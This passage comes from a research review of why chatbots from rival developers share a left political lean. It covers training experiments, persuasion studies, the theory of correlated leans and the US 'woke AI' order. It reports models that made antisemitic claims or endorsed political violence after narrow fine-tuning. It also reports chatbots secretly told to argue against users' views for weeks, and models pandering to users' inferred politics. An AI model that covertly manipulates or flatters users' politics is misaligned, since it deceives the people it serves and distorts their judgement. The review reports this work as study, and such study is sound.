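*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* trained GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, most of them about a single subject. Some sets had 200 answers about economics, written from a left-wing, right-wing or balanced perspective. Others had 100 answers about music that mentioned no party, politician or policy. The right-coded music answers expressed a preference for country, and the left-coded ones for pop, indie and hip-hop.

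| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Economic axis | Social axis |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | −8.4 | −8.1 |
| Left-wing economics | −10.0 | −9.5 |
| Balanced economics | −3.5 | −5.7 |
| Right-wing economics, academic tone | −4.0 | −6.6 |
| Right-wing economics, chatbot tone | +1.4 | −6.0 |
| Left-coded music | −9.6 | −8.8 |
| Right-coded music | +3.4 | +6.1 |

Training GPT-4.1 on a hundred answers about music moved it from deep in the libertarian left to the authoritarian right. Its agreement with Germany's far-right AfD rose from 24% to 89% on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice quiz. The researchers had picked the music to suggest a conservative, working-class American, but none of the answers dealt with abortion, crime or taxes. The model seems to have generalized from the musical tastes to the other opinions of the kind of person who would hold them.

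This kind of training is a poor way to build a good conservative chatbot. The model trained on right-coded music also made antisemitic claims, and the one trained on left-wing economics expressed openness to political violence when asked to make the case for revolution. Some of the effect may come from loose associations between words, since models trained on right-wing economics also became slightly more likely to choose "right" over "left" and "starboard" over "port" in questions about physical directions. In Gemma 3, a smaller open model, the economics data shifted answers the same way but by much less.

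The experiment most relevant to the shared lean trained GPT-4.1 on 50 answers to workplace questions, written in the style of a human-resources consultant. This moved the model's answers on unrelated subjects to the left, 90% as far as training on the 200 left-wing economics answers did. The workplace answers stressed structural causes and the affected employee's perspective, so they were hardly neutral. But the result makes Rozado's guess about cultural norms much more concrete. Most developers want an assistant that sounds polite, professional and inclusive, and a model may associate that manner with left-leaning politics.

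When the researchers mixed in an equal number of ordinary assistant answers on programming and how-to questions, the model trained on right-wing economics stayed significantly shifted in only two of ten subject areas, while the one trained on left-wing economics stayed shifted in all ten. GPT-4.1's existing lean may have pulled the model trained on right-wing economics back toward the left, which would help explain why developers find it easier to move a model to the right than to keep it there.

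Training on the balanced economics answers moved GPT-4.1 almost five points to the right, fairly close to where Sakhawat and colleagues' audit placed Claude Sonnet 4 (−4.6, −5.5). Since another Claude model wrote those answers, GPT-4.1 may have picked up some of Claude's position. It may also just have learned to give more balanced answers. Comparing the result with training on balanced answers by human writers would help distinguish these explanations.

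Researchers can shift a model's political answers without training it. Gurgurov and colleagues altered internal activity while the models were answering, which reliably moved their answers toward other political positions in several languages.

### Which causes have the best evidence

Of the possible sources of a shared lean, post-training has the strongest evidence. Researchers have changed models' post-training and seen their positions on the Political Compass shift, sometimes after only a hundred examples. Post-training also moved both Llama 3 models left on economics on every questionnaire. These experiments show that post-training can shift a model's political position, but they don't identify which part of it matters in commercial models.

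Shared training text ranks second among the possible explanations. The evidence is mostly correlational and in English, and OLMo 3 is the only model family in which Ceron and colleagues could trace the lean through every training stage. But shared text best explains why rival developers' models are similar, because even datasets that have no documents in common lean the same way.

Training for accuracy has the third-strongest support. In a controlled experiment, Fulay and colleagues found that it produced a left lean in 11 of 12 cases, but they tested only small reward models, and the lean was reversed on taxes and the death penalty. Training for harmlessness is a plausible cause of the cultural lean, but Hagendorff argues for it without an experiment. Human raters come next. Reward models trained on their preferences do lean left, but the reasons may have little to do with the raters' own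 politics. Learning from other models' outputs has the weakest support. Model size is not ranked because it can make a lean more visible without creating one.

The most likely explanation combines the first two. Web text gives base models a mild left lean, and post-training toward a similar kind of assistant strengthens it. Where developers want different things from their assistants, as they seem to on questions about China, the same process would make their models diverge.

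## Persuasion experiments: what a leaning model does to its users

A lean that many models share matters politically only if it changes what users think or how they vote. Researchers have run many randomised experiments on AI persuasion, and most found sizeable effects. But most of these experiments told the model which side to argue, which overrides its default position. They show how much a company or campaign could sway users by instructing a chatbot. Measuring the effect of a shared default requires letting models answer as they usually do, and the few experiments that did so found much smaller effects or none.

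### Models told to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest experiments, with 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 participants. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. Both had more effect than using a larger model or tailoring the message to the user. The methods worked by getting models to give more information, but they also made the models' factual claims less accurate.

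Lin and colleagues' study in *Nature* took place around real elections. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, puts the shift at about ten points in both Canada's federal election and Poland's presidential election in 2025, more than in the original American experiment. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models were more persuasive than a group of skilled people that included four world debating champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extended the research from opinions to behaviour, using eight real British petitions.

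The direction of these effects depends on the instruction given to the model. Aldahoul and colleagues told models to argue for either a conservative or a liberal position on guns, immigration, policing or taxes, and participants moved toward whichever position the model argued for. A developer could therefore use a chatbot that leans left by default to push users to the right.

### Models with an assigned lean

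Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats access to GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, without telling them it might be biased. Participants used it to learn about two obscure political topics and to divide a city's remaining budget between education, welfare, public safety and veterans.

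Participants often moved toward the model's side, even when it opposed their own. After talking to the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. These are large changes for a short chat, but the researchers had told the model what position to take on each topic, so its lean was probably much stronger than a typical model's default lean.

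The neutral version produced a more relevant result, moving both Republicans and Democrats to the left on topics that liberals usually support, such as multi-family housing. The model's default lean could explain this shift. But every participant talked to some version of the model, so learning what multi-family housing is may have had the same effect.

### Models left to their default lean

While Joe Biden was still running for re-election, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models sway voters when not instructed to persuade them. Of 935 registered American voters, 695 discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B or GPT-4 Turbo, in conversations of five exchanges. The other 240 wrote their own thoughts about political topics. All three models favoured Biden in these conversations.

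Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, and his lead among participants who preferred one candidate rose from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. These changes are similar in size, because moving 1.6 points from Trump to Biden changes the gap between them by 3.2. Compared with the group that only wrote, each model increased support for Biden by 1.5 to 2.3 points.

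The experiment can't show that the lean caused this. No model's answers favoured Trump or were neutral, and the comparison group read nothing about either candidate's policies, so new information could also have moved people. Results for individual models were mixed too. Llama 3's answers favoured Biden most strongly, and they moved undecided participants furthest, from 50 to 57 points. But they barely moved Trump's supporters, whose average for Biden went from 6.8 to 7.6. GPT-4 was the least one-sided of the three, yet its Trump supporters moved more, from 8.2 to 11.5. This may be because an obvious lean puts off people who disagree with it.

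Voters can also look things up without a chatbot, and those other sources may lean too. In *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) at Britain's AI Security Institute had 1,147 British residents research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model, and the others used a search engine.

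Participants became more progressive on the subjects they researched, whichever tool they used. The estimated shift was 0.23, and using a chatbot instead of a search engine added only 0.02. The uncertainty range for that difference runs from −0.12 to 0.16, so chatbots could still have a noticeably larger or smaller effect than search. But if models get much of their lean from web text, as the evidence on training data suggests, we would expect both tools to produce a similar shift. Some of the movement toward Biden in Potter and colleagues' experiment might therefore have happened even if participants had spent the same time searching the web.

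In a second experiment by Luettgau and colleagues, with 1,711 people, telling GPT-4o to persuade them made no difference. This seems to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, but the participants were looking up facts, and about half the time the model argued for a view they already held.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of a model's wording more directly. In the study, 1,912 Americans read either Wikipedia's or GPT-4o's summaries of the 1919 Seattle general strike and the 1968 student protests that led to ethnic studies departments. All the summaries were factually accurate, so a difference in opinions afterwards should come mainly from framing and emphasis.

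On a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal), readers of GPT-4o's default summaries averaged 3.57 on related political questions, compared with 3.47 for Wikipedia's readers. Summaries that GPT-4o had written with a deliberately liberal slant had about twice this effect. The effect of the default summaries is statistically significant across all readers, but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, and a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in each group, so the overall result looks fragile. Both events summarised were protests by the left, and the experiment compares GPT-4o with Wikipedia, which may not be neutral itself.

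In a preregistered experiment with 1,523 American participants, Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect from models' default leans. For each topic, the researchers chose the models whose survey answers were the most liberal and the most conservative. Participants talked to one of these for three minutes, talked to a model instructed to present both sides, or had no conversation, and then said whether they supported or opposed a policy proposal. Models instructed to argue their side moved participants 10.6 percentage points further than models answering normally, whose estimated effect was −0.2 points.

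This is weaker evidence about a shared lean than it seems. The main comparison is between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning models, so a slight leftward push common to all of them would cancel out. Comparing each group with participants who had no conversation or a balanced one avoids this problem. Those comparisons show almost no movement to the left, but their margin of error includes a drop from 50% to about 45% in the share choosing the conservative side, so a shift like the one Potter and colleagues found could easily go undetected.

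The models' leans may also have barely shown in these chats. Only half of the conversations without an instruction ended on the side that the model's survey answers predicted, compared with 60% of those with an instruction. A questionnaire score seems to predict poorly what a model will argue in three minutes about a particular proposal.

Aldahoul and colleagues took political questions from real ChatGPT conversations and put them to five newer models from different developers. Three other models judged the 883 usable sets of answers, labelling 64% to 80% of each model's answers neutral, 17% to 30% liberal and 3% to 13% conservative. The judges often disagreed, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, if most answers to political questions are neutral, users encounter the default lean only some of the time, which would help explain why its effects are so hard to detect.

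### How often users meet the lean

Luettgau and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters just after the July 2024 general election and found that 13% had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. Most of these people considered chatbots politically neutral. About half said a chatbot had influenced their views, and 63% of those described the influence as liberal.

Still, politics is a small part of what people use chatbots for. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75% of them, elections or voting in about 0.51%, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, or some 25 conversations. These figures are compatible with the British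 survey, because its 13% includes voters who asked a chatbot only one question about the election. Much of the political use is also practical. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), looking for information, writing and working with documents account for 89.5% of users' political messages.

Velez and colleagues tested how this rarity affects persuasion. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed one group's chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. This continued for eight weeks. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject. The rest encountered neither form of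 persuasion.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One openly persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions are spread) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical number of words that raised the subject | 54 per conversation | 212 |

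The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. This can't be because the models were unpersuasive, since the platform used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and both shifted people's views considerably in a separate single-conversation test. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) had also found Claude's Sonnet models more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

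Participants had few conversations in which basic income could come up. Basic income appeared in about 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested questions to create more openings. But rarity explains only part of the gap. Among participants who got a persuasive message, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. A passing remark in an answer about household budgets is evidently much less persuasive than a full discussion.

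Unlike this secret instruction, a default lean can affect answers on any political subject, so users should encounter it more often than they encountered arguments about basic income. But it usually comes without a sustained argument for one side. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the effect of a default lean, though it makes very large effects in ordinary use less plausible.

### From one conversation to an electorate

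Most of these experiments measured opinions immediately after a conversation or a text, so they show little about how long the effects last. Velez and colleagues are among the few who measured opinions again later. Before the main experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to be either positive or balanced. The positive version moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the difference was still 0.101.

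The effect of covert arguments for or against basic income may fade faster. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening for such a conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, but 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. The researchers didn't choose these people at random, so other differences could explain the gap. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no sign that the effect was building up, though repeated exposure could in theory keep renewing a small shift.

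Paid participants also give a chatbot more attention than people usually do, and researchers often choose the subject for them. The task affects how much opportunity a model has to express its lean. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, 81% of first messages about an unfamiliar topic asked what the topic was, and only about 6% of participants asked for the model's opinion. When the same people had to divide a budget, 48% asked for its opinion. Outside experiments, the people who raise politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, and their views tend to be the hardest to change.

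Awareness of a lean may limit its influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked to GPT-4.1 about economic questions on which they disagreed with most economists. The model was less persuasive when the researchers first warned participants that its training data favoured the other party's sources. Participants in Fisher and colleagues' study who noticed the model's bias were swayed just as much as the others, but that comparison wasn't randomised, so the warning experiment is better evidence. If the left lean becomes widely known, conservatives may discount what chatbots tell them. They may also get less left-leaning answers, since models adapt to the politics they infer from users. *AI Pandering* (2026) examines this tendency in ChatGPT and Grok.

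None of these experiments compares a population whose chatbots all lean the same way with one whose chatbots lean in different directions. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) comes closest. Its participants checked four political headlines with a left-leaning chatbot and four with a right-leaning one. In a second experiment, participants chose one of the two chatbots and used it for all eight headlines. This design can show how individuals use chatbots when they can choose between leans, but not how that variety affects an electorate.

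## Theory: what changes when many developers share one lean

The effect of similarity across models, beyond the effect of any single model, is still largely theoretical. Similarity changes the total effect on a population, because the effects of chatbots that lean in different directions partly cancel out. It doesn't make any single conversation more persuasive, since someone who only uses ChatGPT gets the same answers whether or not Claude and Gemini would have agreed.

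### Why competition stops averaging the lean out

Suppose five developers have equal shares of the market, and each chatbot moves its users one point toward its own side. If three lean left and two lean right, the average user moves a fifth of a point to the left. If all five lean left, the average user moves a full point.

To generalise this, we can treat each developer's lean as a number that could have turned out left or right, with the same variance v for everyone. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is roughly the typical size of a lean. If r is the correlation between any two developers' leans, and each lean counts in proportion to its developer's market share s, then:

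variance of the combined lean = v[(1 − r)S + r]

S is the sum of the squared market shares, which competition authorities also use to measure market concentration. The formula splits each developer's lean into a part that all developers share and a part specific to that developer. The developer-specific parts cancel out more as S gets smaller, but the shared part does not cancel at any value of S.

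With five developers with equal shares, S is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2. If their leans are unrelated (r = 0), the variance is 0.2v, and the standard deviation is 0.45 times that of a single model. If r is 0.9, the variance is (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9)v = 0.92v, and the standard deviation is 0.96 times that of a single model. The table gives this multiple for other markets.

| Market | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
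| One developer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One developer with 60%, four with 10% each | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Five equal developers | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| A hundred equal developers | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Breaking up the dominant company in the second row or adding 95 developers to the third would make a large difference at r = 0 but would barely matter at r = 0.9, where competition no longer averages out the lean.

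Nobody knows the real value of r, and nobody can estimate it from a single map of models, because all the models on the map share one history. Still, complete independence looks very unlikely. In the first round of Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, all 14 developers' models averaged left of the economic midpoint. If each developer independently had an even chance of landing on either side, the chance of all 14 landing on the same side would be 1 in 8,192. A badly placed midpoint could explain part of this result. Barmettler's Swiss comparison avoids that problem, and it found that pairs of leading models agreed more closely than colleagues from the same party (92.3% against 88.6%). The same models split widely on referendums, so r probably depends on the questions asked.

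The formula also doesn't measure how much chatbots move people. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 2% of American adults said they often got news from chatbots, and 7% said they sometimes did. Experiments on models left to their defaults have found average shifts of at most about two points. If that 9% of adults moved two points to the left, the average for all adults would move by less than 0.2 points. That could decide only an extremely close election, although the number of users may grow.

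### Checking one chatbot against another

A user might ask a second chatbot whether the first one's answer was fair. The same formula applies, with two equal shares. Averaging two unrelated models reduces the typical lean to 0.71 of a single model's, but if their leans correlate at r = 0.9, averaging reduces it only to 0.97.

The user may also trust an answer too much because the chatbots agree on it. Suppose each chatbot has a 30% chance of giving a slanted answer on some question, always in the same direction. If the chatbots are independent, both are slanted 9% of the time and both are fair 49% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that the answer is slanted falls from 30% to about 16%. If the correlation is 0.9, both are slanted 27.9% of the time and both are fair 67.9% of the time, so agreement lowers the chance only to 29%, though the user probably still feels reassured.

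The closest evidence on this comes from factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and four options per question, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. On the other, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company and other shared features. A user who compares the answers of the two best chatbots may therefore be getting one of the least independent checks.

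Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that such results depend heavily on how much agreement a researcher expects. Two students working independently will give many of the same answers on a test if some questions are easy and others have a tempting wrong answer. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for each item's estimated difficulty, most of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

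However, their correction can also hide real similarity. When they applied it to OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, although those models surely have a lot in common. The similarity reappeared as they added other companies' models. The method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own mistakes, so if every model shares a blind spot, it attributes their errors to the question's difficulty.

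Political questionnaires also include easy questions. Most people reject eugenics, so models' agreement in rejecting it shouldn't count as evidence of a shared lean. A fair test would compare agreement among models with agreement among people who answered the same questions, as Barmettler did with politicians. The cause of a shared mistake hardly matters to the user, though, because a second chatbot that makes the same mistake can't correct the first.

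### Algorithmic monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies a similar problem in hiring. It defines "algorithmic monoculture" as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The usual worry about monoculture comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole harvest if everyone plants the same crop. The paper shows that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a disaster.

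In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the remaining candidate it ranks highest. If both use the algorithm and it ranks the candidates A, C, B, they hire A and C. If one firm had used its own judgement and put B first, they would have hired A and B, which is better if the algorithm was wrong to rank C above B.

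Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always some more accurate algorithm that both firms would rationally adopt even though they would hire better people without it. The first condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on a list is on average better than the runner-up on that list. The second is that a firm does better when the rival that chooses before it has a less accurate ranking.

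This theorem doesn't carry over to political answers. It assumes that every candidate has a true value, whereas people disagree about what a good housing policy should achieve. It also depends on scarcity, because the harm arises when the second firm has to settle for the runner-up on a shared list, but a million people can adopt the same view on rent control. Even without chatbots, voters who read the same newspapers and follow the same parties already make similar mistakes, so their judgements aren't independent.

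Raghavan has since become less worried about hiring. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people unemployed as a variety of algorithms would. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the kind of hiring market it studies. But these results also rely on scarcity, so they can't show that a shared political lean is harmless.

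Hedden and Raghavan's argument about exploration fits politics better. They imagine people who take turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks whichever option has the better record so far. In a monoculture everyone sees the same record, so they may never retry an option that is unlucky at the start. If people are split into groups with separate records, some groups will probably keep trying it. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, the monoculture is more likely to misjudge which option is better.

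Something similar could happen if every chatbot dismissed the same unfashionable policy. But it is mostly governments, not chatbot users, that try out policies. Hedden and Raghavan also note that a small number of people who ignore the recommendations can explore enough for everyone else. There are plenty of such people at present, because few people get their news from chatbots.

### Outcome homogenisation

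Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked at monoculture from the point of view of job applicants. They call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker, and they measure it by comparing how often this happens with how often it would happen by chance:

homogenisation = share of people who fail everywhere ÷ product of the individual failure rates

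If three companies each reject 20% of applicants at random, all three will reject the same 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If the real share is 4%, the measure is 4 / 0.8 = 5. A value of 1 means no more overlap than chance would produce.

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share components to fail the same people more often. On three datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing an underlying model gave mixed results, which depended heavily on how the researchers adapted the model to each task. Developers who start from similar web text could therefore still produce quite different assistants if their post-training differed enough.

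Kim, Garg and colleagues tested the idea on real résumés. In their simulation, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of these shared rejections are unfair.

For political answers, the equivalent of a rejected applicant is an argument that no chatbot mentions. The Washington Post's test gives a rough idea of how common this might be. Gemini gave two left-only answers, so if each model answered the same 30 questions once, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude all left out the right-leaning side on at most two questions. The three models' individual rates predict about 0.7 such questions by chance, so the measure, which divides the observed number by the expected number, can't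 be higher than about 2.9.

One balanced developer can therefore keep an argument from disappearing altogether, but only for people who use its chatbot. Bommasani and colleagues assume in their basic measure that everyone deals with every decision-maker, as a job applicant might apply to every firm. Under those test conditions, someone who asks only GPT-5.5 gets one side most of the time, no matter how balanced Gemini is.

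### Whether the range of arguments gets smaller

A shared lean could also narrow public debate if people use chatbots to write their opinions. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,039 short essays from 195 New York Times debates with essays that GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote on the same questions. Among the human writers, 65.3% of main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% among the models. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models said that people should keep up basic hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Only two of nine human writers made that argument.

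The gap in variety between human writers and models is probably smaller in ordinary life. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors tend to invite people who will disagree. The researchers also reduced each model's essays to one representative argument but counted the human writers individually, which removes some of the models' variety. The comparison still shows that rival developers' models tend to make the same case by default.

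Asking for a variety of essays raised a typical model's coverage to about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together covered 73.9%. Using several chatbots therefore has some value even when they are similar. Together, the models produced 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those made by one person.

Other studies differ on how serious the problem is. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) cites a study of 27 models whose answers contained a much narrower set of claims than a basic web search. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) found that the diversity of models' claims has generally increased over time, and that letting models retrieve documents increases it further. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models' open-ended answers are all alike.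 The original comparison used answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ more than answers to the same prompt. With a fairer baseline, much, but not all, of the effect disappeared.

Models also differ more when they play a role. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that different models covered largely separate ranges of opinion in simulations. It seems that developers' models can produce many different views but converge when nobody asks for a particular one.

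A debate can be narrow without being left-wing. The models' answer about cleanliness is a cautious compromise, and in the New York Times debates with two clear sides, the models took strong positions less often than the human writers (63.4% against 76.1%). Making chatbots politically neutral could therefore leave public debate just as repetitive.

### Arguments for and against variety

Some agreement is harmless. Hedden and Raghavan give the example of film awards, where it may be fine for one actor to win every prize if that actor was the best. The models' shared lean might be harmless in the same way if it comes from learning the same facts. Experiments in which training for truthfulness produced a left lean give this explanation some support.

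Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, draw a distinction that limits this argument. They call an answer correct if people can conclusively verify it or if an overwhelming majority from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call it merely reasonable if the evidence for it is inconclusive or if a significant part of the population agrees. By this standard, it is correct that vaccines don't cause autism, but support for higher taxes on the rich is at most reasonable, and much of the models' shared lean concerns questions like taxes. Most of the models Törnberg and Schimmel tested also crossed to the right of the Political Compass when a conservative Republican asked the questions, which counts against the argument because the evidence on taxes doesn't depend on who is asking.

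A different objection is that more variety would make politics worse. Brookings argues that training rival conservative chatbots would further polarise people who already get their information from separate sources. If half the population uses a chatbot that moves them one point left and the other half uses one that moves them one point right, the average shift is zero, but the two groups are two points further apart. Under the formula, this would be a complete success because the formula measures only the average.

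Brookings didn't measure this effect, but it is plausible, since people may well choose chatbots that agree with them. However, both Democrats and Republicans in the study by Hall and his colleagues preferred answers they considered unslanted, so partisan chatbots may have a smaller market than partisan news channels.

Keeping developers' models alike wouldn't guarantee a shared source of information anyway, because a single chatbot can still separate Democrats from Republicans by giving them different answers. *Safeguarding media pluralism in the online environment*, a study for the Council of Europe (Brogi and Albanesi, 2026), describes this kind of personalisation as creating an "audience of one".

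The remaining argument is that changing a shared source can shift the combined lean more than changing a single model. If a developer with a fifth of the market moves its model one point, the combined lean moves by 0.2 points. If someone changes a source that every developer depends on, and each model moves one point, the combined lean moves by the full point. A popular collection of example answers might offer this kind of influence, as might a company that supplies human raters to several developers. Whoever changed the shared source wouldn't need to own a chatbot, and users couldn't escape the change by switching to another one.

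This follows from the arithmetic, but it is harder to say who has such influence. Ordinary web text would be hard to control, because Ceron and colleagues found a left lean even in datasets that had no documents in common. Post-training data are a more realistic target, since a few hundred examples can shift a model considerably. So far, though, researchers have shifted models one at a time, not several developers' models through a common source. A developer's own later training could also undo the change.

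### Internal and external pluralism

Media policymakers have faced a similar choice for decades. They distinguish internal pluralism, where one organisation presents many viewpoints, from external pluralism, where many organisations each present their own. Klimkiewicz traces the distinction largely to German media regulation. According to Brogi and Albanesi, European policy began with internal pluralism in public broadcasting. External pluralism became important when countries opened their media markets and wanted to stop a few owners from dominating them. The European Court of Human Rights accepts both as legitimate reasons for limiting free expression.

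For chatbots, external pluralism reduces r by making developers' leans less alike, while internal pluralism reduces v by making each model's lean smaller. With five equal developers and r = 0.9, halving every model's lean reduces the typical combined lean from 0.96 to 0.48 times a single model's original lean. This is almost as large a reduction as making all five independent, which lowers it to 0.45.

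Internal pluralism also helps people who use only one chatbot, and it doesn't require them to seek out opponents' views, whereas external pluralism helps them only if they switch. Having more companies won't produce external pluralism if they all train their models in the same way. To reduce r, developers would need different training text, raters or ideas of what a good answer looks like.

Sorensen and colleagues describe three ways to build pluralism into a model. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer, so a question about rent control would get both the argument that it protects tenants and the argument that it reduces the housing supply. A steerable model takes whichever perspective the user asks for. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of people in a country support rent control, 60% of the model's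 answers would support it too.

Only the Overton version gives a single reader both sides. Steerable models offer some of the variety of a market with many developers, but they make it easy for people to hear only their own side. A distributional model would match the public on average even if every developer used it, but each user might see just one opinion. Current models would also be bad at matching the public's spread of opinion. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models imitating social groups show less variety than real people and overrepresent the most common opinion. Sorensen and colleagues present early evidence that standard post-training makes models less representative of that spread.

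Some researchers want to combine the approaches in one product. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a main model that works with several smaller ones, each trained on text from a different community. The main model can summarise their responses, choose the most relevant one or combine their predictions, and the interface could show users the separate responses. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, a single algorithm that pooled many independent judgements hired slightly better people than separate algorithms did. This gives some reason for optimism, but the judgements had to be independent, so smaller models trained on much the same text would add little.

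The market may not supply the right kind of pluralism by itself. In the economic model from *Media market concentration and pluralism*, companies in concentrated markets have an incentive to offer more variety within their own output to attract a wider audience, but the effect on variety between companies is ambiguous. A few large chatbot companies might therefore become more balanced to keep customers on both sides, while smaller ones like Gab look for a niche.

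Regulators would also need to know which kind of pluralism is missing. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Pluralism Monitor* (2026) tracks which news sources AI systems show, cite and leave out, starting with ten countries. If rival chatbots cite the same few outlets, a user could switch between them without getting much new information.

Internal pluralism also has a weakness, because somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn boundary can create false balance by presenting a weak claim as equal to a strong one. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) would have models show a range of views on genuine trade-offs but never treat bribery, for instance, as a legitimate option. *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas* (2024) favors a more lenient approach that encourages many perspectives and relies on competition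 between sources. If every developer adopted the same list of reasonable views, users could not find an omitted view by switching chatbots.

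## Government rules and developers' neutrality targets

The US government and two leading developers have each set out standards for fair political answers from chatbots. All three want less slant, but none aims for variety between developers. If companies work toward the same definition of fairness, their models could move closer to the centre while remaining as similar to each other as they are now.

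### The federal order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that developers have built according to two principles:

- Truth-seeking: the model answers factual questions truthfully, puts accuracy and objectivity first, and admits uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
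- Ideological neutrality: the model is a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The order binds federal agencies and applies to developers only through their contracts with those agencies. It doesn't cover state governments or private customers. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

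The ban covers only intentional partisan judgements. If the shared lean is mostly a by-product of web text and ordinary post-training, as the training experiments suggest, a developer could sell the government a model that scores deep in the libertarian-left quadrant without breaking that rule. The instructions xAI gave Grok in July 2025 are closer to what the order forbids, though a company can also comply by disclosing its system prompt.

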